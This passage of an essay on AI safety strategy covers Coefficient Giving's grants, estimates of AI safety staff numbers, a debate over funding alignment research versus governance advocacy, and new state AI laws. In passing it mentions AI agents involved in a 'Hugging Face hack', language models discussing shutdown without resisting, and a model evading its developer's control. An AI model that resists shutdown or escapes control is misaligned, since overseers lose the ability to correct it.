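| 2026 | On track for more than $1 billion |

In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. That is roughly eight times what the British government's Alignment Project had at its launch. Redwood Research, which helped investigate the Hugging Face hack, is due to get more than $70 million over two years.

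These totals cover only Coefficient Giving's commitments, some of which grantees will spend over several years. They leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. They also leave out policy work, which a separate team at Coefficient Giving handles, so they don't show how it divides its money between alignment and governance. Byrnes guessed in 2025 that it spent about as much on governance and outreach as on technical alignment, but said he didn't know the ratio. Some of the growth pays for compute and higher salaries, so three times the money doesn't mean three times as many researchers.

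The best available head count is in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which estimates full-time equivalents, adding part-time staff together.

| Year | Technical | Non-technical | Non-technical share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 300 | 100 | 25% |
| 2025 | 600 | 500 | 45% |

Technical staff doubled in three years while non-technical staff grew fivefold, and more than half of the 700 people added were in non-technical jobs. The estimate covers the organisations its author could find that focus on AI safety or contribute significantly to it, though a commenter thought dozens were missing. It also predates most of Coefficient Giving's recent growth.

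The 45% figure shows that the field stopped being overwhelmingly technical some time ago, which weakens one of Casper's complaints. It doesn't measure whether the field made the shift Larsen and colleagues asked for, with 40 to 60% of alignment researchers working on buying time. Their version of buying time included technical work, and plenty of non-technical work has nothing to do with delay.

Coefficient Giving says that staff time is now the main limit on its impact, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. More money for governance therefore doesn't necessarily take researchers away from alignment. The two fields compete most directly for experienced people who could work in either.

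### The argument over funding advocacy

After well over a decade of work on alignment theory, MIRI announced in January 2024 that its priorities were now policy first, public communication second and research third. It thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time without an international halt. Its draft treaty came out of that decision. MIRI still considers alignment necessary, so it turned to governance to buy time.

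*Safety-concerned EAs should prioritize AI governance over alignment*, a post from the time of GPT-4, argued that much alignment research also makes AI more capable, and that outsiders can contribute little because the best models are inside the companies. It added that even if an outsider found a safeguard, a company in a race might not take the time to use it. The post recommended joining PauseAI, a group that campaigns for an international moratorium, and doing ordinary political work such as writing letters and putting up posters.

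One reply disputed the premise that alignment had turned out to be harder than expected, arguing that language models could reason, make simple plans and discuss being shut down, yet generally followed instructions and didn't resist. Someone else pointed out that this might still favour governance, since an easy problem needs less money. The first commenter agreed but said it would change which kind of governance to fund. If alignment is hard, the priority is a way to delay AI until people can be reasonably confident about it, whereas if it is easy, the priority is to prevent misuse and stop AI from making a catastrophic war more likely.

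That is a better way to divide a budget than choosing between "alignment" and "governance". It also means new evidence should move money between kinds of governance. The Hugging Face hack has since weakened the commenter's evidence, but the agents were far from plotting to take over. The incident therefore supports spending more on delay, but it doesn't show that alignment is hopeless.

In another exchange, a commenter defended technical research, arguing that companies would adopt a solution if it was cheap enough, because safe AI sells better and shareholders would earn nothing if AI killed them. The commenter thought this was a better bet than trying to out-lobby an industry that would soon be raising hundreds of billions of dollars. But the commenter wanted to fund both approaches, and pointed out that very few people can do both AI research and AI governance advertising, so funders can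 move money between the two but most people can't usefully move their time.

The essayist on the other side replied that they had no complaint about technical research but wanted money to move from governance research to governance advocacy. The commenter, having read more of the argument, agreed. On this version, the dispute is about whether to fund another policy paper or someone to persuade legislators to act on the existing ones. Policy researchers would probably be better at switching to advocacy than machine learning researchers, although writing a careful report and winning a vote take quite different skills.

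If success requires both finding an adequate method and getting every developer to use it, the same improvement is worth more on whichever is less likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of finding a method is 50%, the chance that every developer would use it is 20%, and the two are independent. The chance of success is then 10%. Spending that raises the first figure by five percentage points brings the chance of success to 11%, while spending that raises the second by five points brings it to 12.5%. Casper puts the first figure high, which is why he favours institutions. The commenter who expected companies to adopt a cheap solution puts the second high, which favours research. The example leaves out a ban, which could succeed without any method.

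Advocates also need to know what they are asking for. An essay from about 2022 described hypothetical outside auditors for AI companies and an independent tip line where worried employees could report a dangerous project. Illinois now requires such auditors. It also requires large developers to give employees an anonymous way to report dangers internally, and it protects employees who report to the state. A sceptic commented on the essay that the only useful advice to OpenAI was not to build AGI, and that OpenAI would ignore it. The essay's writer and the sceptic have both been partly right, since advocates of oversight have won laws in three states and advocates of a halt have won short voluntary pauses.

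Advocates of a temporary delay may need to persuade only a few officials before a crisis, and they can stop campaigning once those officials act. Advocates of a permanent limit need to win the argument again with each new government, even after years in which nothing has gone wrong. Supporters of lasting institutions instead address the people an AI system affects, who need help to understand and challenge a decision.

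### Paying to keep power spread out

Measures against concentration of power come late in a budget for buying time, usually as safeguards on the delay itself, such as expiry dates. These safeguards succeed if the emergency powers end on time. Under a permanent ban, the enforcer keeps its powers, so courts and legislatures would need the means to check it for as long as the ban lasts. Someone who mainly wants to spread power would first fund defences, wide access to AI and independent checks on AI companies, and would never consider the work finished.

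Someone who wants power spread widely might also worry about who funds AI safety. Coefficient Giving's funding across all causes totalled more than $1 billion in 2025. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* says that more than $200 million of this came from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, so one couple's foundation supplied most of the money. Public programmes like the Alignment Project reduce that dependence but make researchers depend on a government instead.

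The new Illinois and New York laws address ownership a little, by requiring large private developers to name everyone who owns 5% or more of the company. But both acts define catastrophic risk as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, and they exclude lawful activity by the federal government. This definition would cover a model that evades its developer's control and causes such harm, but not a president who lawfully replaced officials with AI systems loyal to him or an economy that gradually stopped needing its workers.
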